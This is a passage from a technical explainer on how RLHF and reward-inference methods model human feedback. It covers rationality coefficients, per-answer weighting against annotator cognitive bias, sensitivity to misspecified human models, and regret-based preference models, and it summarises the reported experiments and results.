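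Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best value changed from one reward function to another, so a value measured on known tasks did not transfer to new ones. When the optimism or pessimism was strong, no reward function could explain the behaviour well at any β. With extreme myopia, the Boltzmann rule fitted the behaviour well under almost every reward function, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the robot can identify the true reward function.

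The benefit of fitting β also depended on the type of feedback. For myopic people, it improved inference from comparisons when their bias was within a limited range, but made no significant difference to inference from stops.

Comparisons have a simple limit. Suppose three people in four prefer the worse of two responses because of a shared bias. The Bradley–Terry model fits their answers best when the worse response leads by

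(ln 3) / β

points. Changing β changes the size of the lead but never its direction. A fixed β can make the reward model less confident, but can't make it prefer the better response.

### A different β for each answer

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gets around this limit by reducing β only for answers that look biased. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that answer is

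β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. If biased answers outnumber sound ones by three to one, the better response wins once the biased answers have less than a third of the β of the sound ones.

The researchers turned about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases into choices between a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer, trained a reward model on those preferences, and then trained a language model on the reward. Before training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

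| Biased to sound preferences | Sound answers after training with β = 1 | Sound answers after training with a β for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

At three to one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, and so did random values, so the improvement came from identifying which answers to distrust. Compared with β = 1, accuracy rose by more than 80 points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where the judge did little better than guessing.

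The test favoured the method in some respects. Every question had a correct answer, and the researchers used labelled examples to calibrate the judge and choose k and θ. Many requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check the judge against. The paper also acknowledges a risk of paternalism, since a language model decides which human preferences count.

Because β depends on which response the person picked, the probabilities of picking each response need not add up to one, so the result is no longer a model of how people choose. It is closer to a weighting of the training data, with the judge supplying information that the comparisons lack.

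### Small errors in the model

No model of people will be exactly right, and a slightly wrong one can give a very wrong reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible.

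The construction changes only how likely the person is to take the exact actions in the data. This barely alters the overall distribution of actions, but maximum-likelihood inference evaluates the distribution only at those actions. A real person is unlikely to choose one exact steering angle much more or less often than the angles next to it.

Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for better-behaved models:

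expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person ‖ model)

Here the KL divergence is between the person's action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the reward weights change. With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. If the behaviour depends only weakly on the weights, c is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful.

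This result requires that once raising a reward weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch. Even a simple navigation task in the paper violates this condition. The result also assumes that the correct model would identify a single true reward function, ignoring the ambiguity in most feedback.

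To test this with real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's assumed model of the players from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, the robot steadily got better at estimating where they were trying to land. But the reward had only one unknown number, and the researchers already had a model trained on the players' behaviour, which a designer guessing at people's biases would lack.

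### What people judge in a short clip

The model can also be wrong about what people are comparing. The usual model assumes they compare the total reward in each clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, contrast this with a model in which people compare each clip's regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones.

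Participants watched clips of a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose a vehicle starts ten moves from the destination. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In another, it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. With β = 1, the usual model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first clip. But the vehicle ends the first clip 13 moves from the destination and the second clip only seven moves away, so the first clip has a regret of 5 and the second has none. The regret model predicts that 99% will prefer the second clip.

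If actions have no random outcomes, the two models agree about complete trajectories that start from the same state, because regret is then the best possible return minus the actual return. They also largely agree when a language model gives a single response. The difference matters for short clips, such as those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

Without any instruction, people's comparisons fitted the regret model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried to change how people answered rather than the model. Participants already knew the game's scoring rules, so the aim was to change how they used them when comparing clips.

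| Change | Participants in each group | Closer to the summed-reward model? | Closer to the regret model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to use one of the models | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

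The question about summed reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one about regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Even this small change in wording can therefore alter what the comparisons mean. Showing people the summed reward or regret isn't practical in ordinary use, because it requires already knowing the reward function.

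In most of the experiments, bringing people's answers closer to a model also improved the reward functions learned with that model. The exception was teaching people to use summed reward in the same game. Their answers fitted the model much better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from them performed relatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what summed reward can identify from these clips, even when people follow the model closely.
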